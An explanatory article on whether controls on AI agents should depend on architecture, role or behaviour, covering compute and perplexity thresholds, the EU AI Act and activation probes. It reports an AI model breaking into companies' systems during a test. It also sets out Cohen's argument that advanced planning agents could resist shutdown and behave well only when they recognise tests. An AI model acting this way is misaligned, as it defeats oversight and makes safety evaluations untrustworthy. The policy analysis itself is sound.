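# Should controls on AI agents depend on how a system is built, what role it plays, or how it behaves?

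## What is a control on an AI agent, and what can decide whether it applies?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction between steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applicants. A control is any restriction or duty that a law or an organisation places on an agent, or on the people who build and run it. For example, a law might require a developer to test an agent for bias before selling it, or a bank might forbid its agents to make a payment until an employee approves it.

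Whoever writes a control on AI agents has to decide which agents it covers, and can define them by how they are built, what job they do or how they behave. This choice has become more urgent as agents have grown more capable. In September 2026, Google reported that one of its Gemini models had broken into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using guessed login details and information from the web. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU says its existing rules give regulators the tools they need, but that legal experts doubt how far those powers reach.

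### How an agent works

An AI agent consists of a model and a wrapper. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. In today's agents it is usually a large language model, which on its own can only produce text and cannot open a file or send an email. The wrapper is the software around the model that turns it into a product or an agent, and it includes instructions, a loop, memory, tools and permissions. Engineers often call the wrapper a "harness" or "scaffolding". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails.

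Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the parts fit together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user types a request, for example to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The wrapper combines the request with general instructions, a list of available tools and a statement of permissions into a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The permissions specify which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network and when it must ask the user before running a command. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that displays the documentation file. If the model requests a tool call, the wrapper runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

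The permissions do not cover every tool. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but third-party tools run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. Two copies of Codex with the same model can therefore differ considerably in how much damage they could do. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an agent's behaviour depends on four layers (model, harness, tools and environment), and the stakes differ when the same agent runs on a company laptop inside the corporate network rather than on a personal phone.

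Some products have a model and tools but are not agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code, from agents, where the model directs the steps and the use of tools. Anthropic acknowledges that its customers use the word "agent" for both. The difference matters to a rule-maker mostly because agents are less predictable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's work as a path of steps, each of which the model chooses while the agent runs. Two runs on the same task can take different paths, and data that the agent retrieves early can end up in an email several steps later. A regulator who examines the product on the day of its release therefore cannot predict everything it will do.

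### The trigger and the duty

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps a company hire staff. It screens CVs against the job requirements, ranks the candidates, schedules interviews through a calendar, drafts emails to those who progress and those who do not, and conducts a first screening by chat. A legislature that wants to control such assistants faces two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether the control applies to this assistant, and the fact that makes it apply is the trigger. The second is what the company must then do, such as keep records, test for bias, leave the final decision to a person, or perhaps withdraw the product.

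*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) separates a rule's trigger from its substance when discussing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's trigger was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP). Its substance was a duty to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against harms such as mass casualties. Many critics objected to the trigger, which is a different complaint from saying the duties were too heavy.

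The trigger for a control and the duty it imposes can concern different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a law that would regulate a developer's wider activities, including how it guards against insider threats, once it trains a single model above 10^26 FLOP. The same trigger could also lead to duties of very different weight, from regular disclosure to the licences and continuous inspections that nuclear plants face.

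### Three kinds of trigger

With an architecture-based trigger, whether a control applies depends on the system's design, training, size or tested capability. An inspector would check whether the hiring assistant runs a model in a loop with tools, or how much compute went into training the model, but would not need to know what the company uses the assistant for.

A role-based trigger depends on the job or field of use, so the inspector mainly checks whether the assistant ranks applicants. It may not matter whether a language model or an old-fashioned scoring formula produces the ranking.

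A behaviour-based trigger depends on what the system does, in tests or in use. The inspector checks, for example, whether the assistant gave equally qualified candidates different scores or sent rejections that no employee had seen.

These facts become known at different times. A developer knows the design before release, the role becomes clear when someone sells the assistant for a purpose or puts it to work, and its conduct can be observed only once it runs. One of these can also change while another stays the same. If the company replaces the loop with a fixed sequence of steps, the assistant may no longer fall into a category defined by architecture, even though it still ranks the same people. The company can also change the assistant's role without changing its design, by having it answer questions about holiday pay instead.

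### Proxies and their errors

A legislature worried about unfair hiring would ideally cover exactly the assistants that will treat applicants unfairly. Nobody can check in advance which ones will, so the legislature picks a feature that is easy to check and uses it as a proxy for the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to this as such, since the law "uses proxies all the time". A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it follows the risk, and for how long.

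Training compute is the proxy most written about. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says compute is attractive because developers can measure it, and estimate it before training begins, and regulators can verify it. Capabilities are much harder to measure and generally unknown until training is over, and risk is even harder to measure. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can easily stop serving its purpose.

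The Institute cites the US export controls of the 1990s as a warning. They defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

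A category is over-inclusive when it catches cases that need no control, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 hiring tools are unfair enough to need a control. A rule that covers every tool that runs in a loop and calls other software catches 400 tools, of which 60 are unfair. So 340 tools are controlled needlessly, and 40 unfair ones are missed. The legislature then narrows the rule to tools that also send rejections without human approval. The rule now catches 90 tools, of which 45 are unfair. Needless cases have fallen from 340 to 45, but missed cases have risen from 40 to 55. Adding a condition can never reduce the number of missed cases, because it can only remove tools from the category.

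A definition of which systems to control can cover too much or too little. According to O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, New York City set up a task force in 2017 to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems", and a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its aim to defining which systems should come under oversight. A definition limited to complex modern AI, on the other hand, would have missed the algorithm that UK regulators used in 2020 to set school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. That algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, yet it raised the familiar problems of bias and led to high-level resignations.

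Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affect access to a job, and it defined "decision" very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business could have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. A court might have read the bill more narrowly.

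### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws six requirements for definitions of this kind from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. He then rates three ways of defining a category against them: by technical approach ("how it is made"), by application ("what it is used for") and by capability ("what it can do"). Definitions by technical approach or capability give architecture-based triggers, and definitions by application give role-based ones. In the last three columns, "yes" means the requirement is met.

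| Requirement | What it demands of a definition | Origin | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that do | Effectiveness | No | No | No |
| Precise | Shows clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
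| Understandable | Makes sense to people without expert knowledge | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Allows a check with little effort, on information usually to hand | Good legislative practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Good legislative practice | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Under the proportionality principle in the Treaty on European Union, EU action may not go beyond what its objectives require. Legal certainty means that people must be able to know exactly what a rule obliges them to do. Similarly, under the American vagueness doctrine, a statute fails if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. A regulation can be void if it violates a higher-ranking principle like these, but usually not merely because it is impracticable or inflexible.

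Schuett argues that a rule covering reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, would also cover programs that play games, and that a rule covering the ability to move physical objects would treat an industrial robot like a vending machine. Schuett also argues that both kinds of rule would miss some relevant risks, because no single technique or ability accounts for all of them.

Some of the ratings are open to dispute. Schuett rates applications as under-inclusive because systems used in the same field pose different risks, but that is a reason to call them over-inclusive. He notes that a recruiting system built on simple statistics does not pose the same risks as one that learned from labelled examples, and a rule for "recruiting systems" would cover both. The Texas advertisement also supports calling applications over-inclusive. He rates capabilities as practicable because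 some of them already have legal definitions, but that does not make them easy to test, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks they are far harder to measure than compute. He also leaves out any category based on what a system has done, although he quotes with approval two scholars who prefer "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" to rules about which cars count as robots.

Since no category passes every test, Schuett recommends combining them. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition (an application) in law enforcement when it relies on supervised learning (a technique). The added conditions reduce over-inclusion, but in the invented case above, adding conditions also left 15 more unfair tools outside the rule.

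A rule that joins its conditions with "or" covers more systems than one that joins them with "and", and SB 1047 went through both versions. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those, so it could include new models that needed less compute. The final text dropped the alternative and required both the compute and a training cost above $100 million, which excluded models that were cheap to train.

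### Resistance to escape

Rules for agents need a seventh test, not on Schuett's list, for how easily a developer can take a product out of the category without changing its risk. This test concerns changes that developers make in response to the rule, whereas under-inclusiveness concerns cases that the definition already misses, and flexibility concerns changes in technology that would have happened anyway. The Institute for Law & AI cites Goodhart's law here, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

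Developers have more reason to leave a controlled category when leaving is easier than complying. Renaming the hiring assistant takes almost no effort. Replacing the loop with fixed steps takes some engineering and may make the product a little worse. Removing the ranking of applicants would take away most of what the customer is paying for. If the developer leaves a behaviour-based category by making the assistant treat people fairly, the rule has worked. The risk with such a category is that unfair conduct stays hidden during tests.

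Experts disagree about how well training compute does on this test. The Institute for Law & AI calls it difficult to manipulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, in effect, that this depends on what counts toward the total. They ask whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and restarted from an earlier point, and they expect firms to exploit the answers to stay just under the threshold. Their argument is stronger, at least for models near a threshold. These choices would hardly matter for a model at ten times the threshold.

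Triggers that name a dangerous property directly have a worse weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a tendency to deceive brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Not looking is about the easiest way to avoid regulation, since it means doing less work.

### Agents in EU law

EU law has no separate legal category of "agent". The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many distinct tasks. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that "AI agent" has no legal definition and holds that these two categories are enough to cover agents. Nannini and colleagues think the legislature left agents out deliberately because it wanted a definition it would not have to rewrite whenever designs changed. When an agent is built on another company's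 general-purpose model, regulators therefore have two things to regulate, the model and the system, and often a different firm is answerable for each.

Most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that agents are not necessarily among them. The hiring assistant is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so its role triggers the high-risk duties. These duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

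The Act also uses the other kinds of trigger. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, and the ban on harmful manipulation depends largely on conduct.

Whether this is enough for agents is contested. Nannini and colleagues think the framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but they find that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet its requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful because they think the Act rests on two tacit assumptions that are harder to defend for agents: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, and that its risks then stay roughly stable. The Commission describes its own thinking on agents as preliminary. The high-risk duties for a hiring assistant depend on its use in recruiting, so they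 apply whether or not its maker calls it an agent.

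## Can controls depend on what a system is?

A trigger based on architecture lets a regulator act before a system has done any harm. Researchers and legislators have suggested four possible triggers: the training method, the loop in which an agent acts, properties inside the network, and the model's size or capability. The loop is part of the wrapper, while the other three are features of the model.

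### Training method

The strictest proposal would ban one type of agent outright. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody should develop "long-term planning agents" above a certain level of capability. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described such an agent on the Center for AI Policy podcast that year as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal best over a long period. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period.

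Cohen worries that a very advanced agent of this type would be extremely good at obtaining reward. To make its future reward as certain as possible, it would have to remove anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch it off. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do and does not rule out that tampering with its own reward signal would be worthwhile. Cohen thinks some long-term planning agents would in theory be harmless or even "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build them.

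Regulators usually deal with this kind of uncertainty by testing each product, but Cohen argues that no valid test exists for this danger. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it a real opportunity to escape, and the agent might take it. A fake opportunity only works if the agent believes it is real, because an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, knowing that developers release the agents that pass. Cohen expects that fake opportunities could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that recognises them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some support to this premise. He wrote in November 2026 that developers should expect models to become still better at noticing tests, as quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

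To apply the ban, a regulator would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure. It would then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce them, and forbid anyone to train a long-term planning agent with that many resources. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the central rule, under which an agent counts as "dangerously capable" if its training used enough resources "to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The regulator could therefore apply the ban without showing that an agent could escape, as long as it could not rule this out. Cohen suggests training compute as a crude measure of resources but has not settled on a figure, mentioning 10 to the power of twenty-something FLOP, or perhaps thirty-something. He would exempt systems that purely imitate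 people because he thinks that improving an imitator only makes it more like a person.

The definition is deliberately over-inclusive. Cohen accepts that it would stop some harmless systems, and he is not optimistic that anyone can draw a tight boundary. Over-inclusion does more harm under a ban than under most other controls, because a ban prevents a harmless system from being used at all, while a reporting duty only adds unnecessary paperwork. Under the EU's proportionality principle, a legislature could probably defend such a broad ban only if it thought the feared harm both very large and reasonably likely, and Cohen himself describes academic opinion on the danger as very divided.

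The definition also doesn't specify how long "long" is. For some designs, an inspector could find the answer in the training code. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it earns in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. That agent plainly falls outside the definition. Commercial language models are harder to classify. In 2024 Cohen called them reinforcement learners in a technical sense, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes from OpenAI's own figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to "reasoning" models, which work through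 a problem before they answer. Few leading models could now be called pure imitators, but the definition doesn't settle whether training on tasks that last hours or days makes them long-term planners.

A developer could also move the planning out of the network. Osogami describes agents in which a separate program searches through possible plans and uses a language model only for parts of the task. The definition probably covers such an agent, since the whole agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans. But the compute limit would miss it if the regulator counted only the operations used to train the network. Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest, so in practice the ban's effectiveness would depend on the compute limit.

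### The execution loop

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, place the dividing line in the wrapper. They compare how eleven frameworks describe agents with the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. The frameworks include the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, guidance from authorities in Britain, New Zealand and New South Wales, and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. They conclude that none of the eleven describes agents accurately, and they sort the mistakes into four categories.

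Descriptions of AI agents are often anthropomorphic. The New South Wales guidance, for example, describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego object that this language draws regulators' attention to a machine's supposed judgement, when they could be auditing the permissions the developer gave it.

The term "architectural conflation" refers to treating the number of agents as what matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. A European Commission report does the same. But a single model that can change a live database may do more harm than a dozen models that only send each other messages.

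The "levels of autonomy" fallacy appears in the AI Act and the NIST framework, which both use the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego argue that autonomy is a structural change, because a product either runs its model in a loop with tools or does not. On this view, the G7 countries are wrong to single out the "most advanced" models in their AI principles, because even the largest model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older, smaller one has a great deal if it runs in a loop and can write to a database.

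The learning-and-memory myth is the belief that agents keep learning while they work. In a standard product, the model stays fixed after release, and its "memory" is stored text that the wrapper copies back into the prompt. Osmond and Jego warn that a law might require a new assessment whenever an agent "learns", even though the model has not changed. They are right about the mechanism, but their conclusion is weaker because new text in the prompt can change what an agent does. A regulator who cares about the agent's conduct may therefore have good reason to reassess it.

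The claim about levels is also only partly right. Adding a loop is a change of kind, since a model without one cannot act on the result of its own last action. But products that have the loop still differ greatly, and many of those differences are of degree. Osmond and Jego themselves define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution, and a developer can require that step for every action, for payments only, or for nothing. Osogami proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take in a row on its own, which is also a matter of degree. In the simplest version, a regulator who knows that sequences of up to T−1 actions carry very low risk may allow sequences of T. A control triggered by the loop alone would treat an agent that takes three steps the same as one that takes three thousand.

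Osmond and Jego offer their own definition for legislators to adopt. They define an agentic AI system as "an autonomous computational system that pursues defined goals" by perceiving context, planning and carrying out actions in several steps, with access to tools, external systems and other agents. The system needs minimal human intervention once someone has set its objectives. It adapts its behaviour to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

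This definition fits poorly with the criticism that precedes it. It never mentions the loop, "perceiving" and "planning" are the kind of human vocabulary that Osmond and Jego object to elsewhere, and "minimal" intervention is a matter of degree. The final condition would cause the most trouble in court because, read literally, it excludes any system that operates without guardrails, so a developer could leave the category by making the product more dangerous. A legislature would do better to define the loop directly, for example as "software that repeatedly runs a model's output as commands and returns the results to the model". An inspector with access to the code could check that quickly.

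Such a rule could still cover far too many products. If most AI products come to contain a loop, having one will be a weak indicator of a product's risk. Osmond and Jego report that companies are quickly building these systems into professional work and consumer products, though they do not count them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI products are dangerous and that all 50 contain a loop. A rule based on the loop needlessly covers 150 products if 200 contain one, and 850 if 900 do. It misses no dangerous product in either case. The spread of loops therefore weakens the case for attaching burdensome controls to the loop alone, though it does not show that Osmond and Jego have described agents wrongly.

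The rule would miss some harmful systems because they have no loop, such as an unfair hiring tool that follows fixed steps. Osmond and Jego would answer that they are concerned with the risks peculiar to agents. But they attribute those risks mainly to permissions and access to tools, which is an argument for looking at what an agent can reach instead. They also think that the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, strictly limits an agent. This is hard to accept, since they dismiss a proposal for AI that refuses to break treaties as "merely advanced prompt engineering" on the grounds that instructions to a model are not hard constraints.

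### Properties inside the network

A regulator might instead try to measure an agent's agency directly. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires. Independent operation is how far it gets by making reasonable assumptions instead of stopping to ask. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. They chose the three parts that come up most often in the literature on agency, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

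Some researchers argue that existing tests of agents confuse agency with ability. A test that counts completed tasks gives a low score both to an incompetent agent that keeps trying and to a competent one that keeps stopping to ask questions. A regulator may want to treat these agents differently.

The proposed instrument is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Researchers fit the weights to examples where they already know whether a property is present, so that the score is high when it is and low when it isn't. Boddy and Joseph build on 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and gave users a dashboard for changing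 these estimates. Boddy and Joseph would train probes for the three parts of agency, using scenarios that take several steps.

The same technique could control the property as well as measure it. Each part of agency would have a slider with a target between −1 and 1. While the model runs, the software would change the activations at certain layers according to

h ← h + αv

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction that the control probe associates with, say, goal persistence, and α is the strength of the push. A second probe would read the result, and a controller would adjust α until the reading matched the target. An agent that works on critical infrastructure might have low preference rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that it stays reliable. A research assistant could have more independence.

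Boddy and Joseph list four uses for such a measurement: compulsory tests before release, separate limits for different industries, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and a hard ceiling for all agents. The ceiling resembles proposals for international limits on training compute. Their paper reports no experiments, and they say the approach still needs validation across fields and agent designs. Chen and colleagues showed that probes can find and alter a model's internal representation of its user. This does not show that models have an equally clear internal direction for persistence, or that adjusting it would leave an agent's other abilities intact.

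Even if the probes worked, they would be awkward as a legal trigger. Boddy and Joseph set α so that one unit moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation on a set of calibration examples, and they expect this to make the sliders comparable across models. But a standard deviation is relative to each model. If one model's persistence varies a lot across the examples and another's hardly varies, a ceiling of 0.5 would not set the same limit for both. People without expert knowledge would also struggle to understand the rule, and enforcers would need access to the inside of the network, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not normally have.

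The wrapper can also make the probe's result misleading. If a model tends to proceed without asking but the software around it requires approval for every command, the probe would show high independence for an agent that has none in practice.

Boddy and Joseph see an important advantage in probing an agent's activations. An agent that behaves well because it knows it is being watched can manipulate its outputs, but they expect it to have less control over its activations. Probing could therefore help with Cohen's problem with safety tests. But the advantage may disappear once regulators use the probe to decide whom to regulate. A developer could train a model until the probe gives a low reading, without making the agent any less persistent, and the regulator would need another test to detect this.

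### Training compute

Legislatures have so far preferred training compute, a number that developers already know. It appears in the EU's AI Act and in the two best-known American attempts to regulate advanced models, which the Institute for Law & AI compares.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for the model's provider | Law |
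| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer must report to the government | Repealed |
| California's SB 1047 (2024), final text | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | The developer must submit a safety plan and take reasonable care | Vetoed |

For most language models, total training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of tokens (the words or parts of words in the training text). Osogami gives a common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the European threshold and about a third of the American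 one. The measure has worked because most language models share the same basic design and differ mainly in size and amount of data, so more compute has generally meant more capability.

Little scientific evidence supports the exact thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research identifies 10^26 operations as the point where catastrophic risk begins. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

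Ball and Ramakrishnan think the proxy stopped working almost at once. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. It came with a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many of the leading models at mathematics and at coding, a skill that matters for the risk of cyberattacks. Experts disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, equalled the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

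These models also do better when they use more computing power to answer a question, known as inference compute. This does not count towards training, so the same model can be weak or strong while its regulatory status stays the same. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw this as a general problem for the laws then in preparation, most of which assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger training runs.

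Osogami considers and rejects counting inference compute as well as training compute. Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and some models are designed to need little compute at inference. It is also unclear what counts as a single run. An agent can store its conclusions and use them a week later, or pass them to another agent that has no record of where they came from. Several companies might also run the same agent on the same problem without knowing of each other, which raises the chance that one of the copies finds a harmful shortcut.

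Training is becoming harder to define. When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 later stages took perhaps 10 to 20 percent. If models one day keep learning after release, legislatures will have to decide whether all the compute they ever use counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a regulated model that discovers a much more efficient network design, which its developer uses to train a second model with compute below the threshold. Legislatures would then have to decide whether the law should cover the second model because a regulated model produced its design. American states might decide this differently, and the same model would then be regulated in some states but not in others.

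Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that all of these questions can be answered, and their objections apply more strongly to some thresholds than to others. The executive order and the final text of SB 1047 made crossing a compute threshold a necessary condition, so neither would have covered o1-mini, however capable it was. Under the AI Act, crossing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, because the Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This fixes much of the under-inclusiveness but sacrifices the certainty that made compute attractive.

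Over-inclusiveness remains a problem and gets worse with time. As computing becomes cheaper, ordinary models will pass any fixed compute threshold, and the regulator's limited staff will have more models to supervise. The regulator can raise the threshold, but it is harder to know by how much because compute is a less reliable guide to capability than it used to be. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should focus on the companies that build the models instead, though they admit that nobody has found a property of models that is a better proxy than compute.

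### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different number in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … , p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

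loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity = e^loss, taking natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options each time. Lower values are better.

Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects the next transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI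 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for such limits on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, which is that it measures the result of training rather than the resources used. If a developer trains an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. Perplexity also avoids Ball and Ramakrishnan's puzzle about a model designed by another model, since a model's score doesn't depend on who or what designed it.

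But perplexity does not solve the problem o1-mini poses, because it describes the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning and before anyone adds a wrapper. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own curve, and called loss an excellent research tool that has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 sets out these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

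Most seriously, loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. As Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's graph also shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A regulator who relied on this measure in those years would have seen almost no change. The curve has moved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the measure has become more informative again.

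Kaplan also objects that developers could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by adjusting training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. He adds that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models depart from what people intend. Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the artificial tasks on which models practise) and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

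In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also find perplexity easy to game. They observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be wrong whenever a Z came up in ordinary English, so its poor perplexity would make it seem less capable than it is. They still think the proposal would be good, though less good than some others, and they consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

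Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because it is normally averaged per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 600. If one company's software divides the page into 600 tokens and the other's into 900, the first model has a loss of 1 per token and the second about 0.67. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit on perplexity would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but differences in training data could still make the same test text easier for one model than for another.

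A limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the leading closed models follow the same pattern as open ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose networks anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is not sure that the result holds for the leading closed models, especially since a cap would push developers to work harder on everything it leaves out.

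The two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki already mentions "other measurements" in his proposal, and Larsen and colleagues note that he himself identifies comparison between companies and progress outside pretraining as problems. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, adding the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers could not determine any of these three from the model's design. To measure its ability to evade monitoring, for example, they would have to monitor it and see what it does.

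## Can controls depend on the role an agent plays?

A bank can use the same agent for holiday requests or loan applications, and most people would want stricter rules for the loans. A role-based trigger allows this, and the regulator only has to know what the agent is for, which is often easier to establish than how much compute went into it or how well it predicts text.

### Three meanings of "role"

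The word "role" has three meanings in this debate. It can mean the agent's job, such as ranking applicants. It can also mean the legal role of the firm behind the agent. Under the AI Act, a provider puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A software company that sells a hiring assistant is its provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Third, "role" can mean the part left to a human, who might approve every rejection, check a sample or see none of them.

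| Rule | Sense of "role" | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | The agent's job | Whether the system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Articles 16 and 26 | The firm's legal role | Which firm has which duties |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The human's part | How people must be able to oversee a system that is already high-risk |
| GDPR (the EU's data protection law), Article 22 | The human's part | Whether the limits on fully automated decisions apply |
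| Texas HB 1709 (2025 bill) | The agent's job | Whether a business must write an impact assessment |
| Job-based permissions in company software | The job of the employee or agent | Which data and functions the software makes available |

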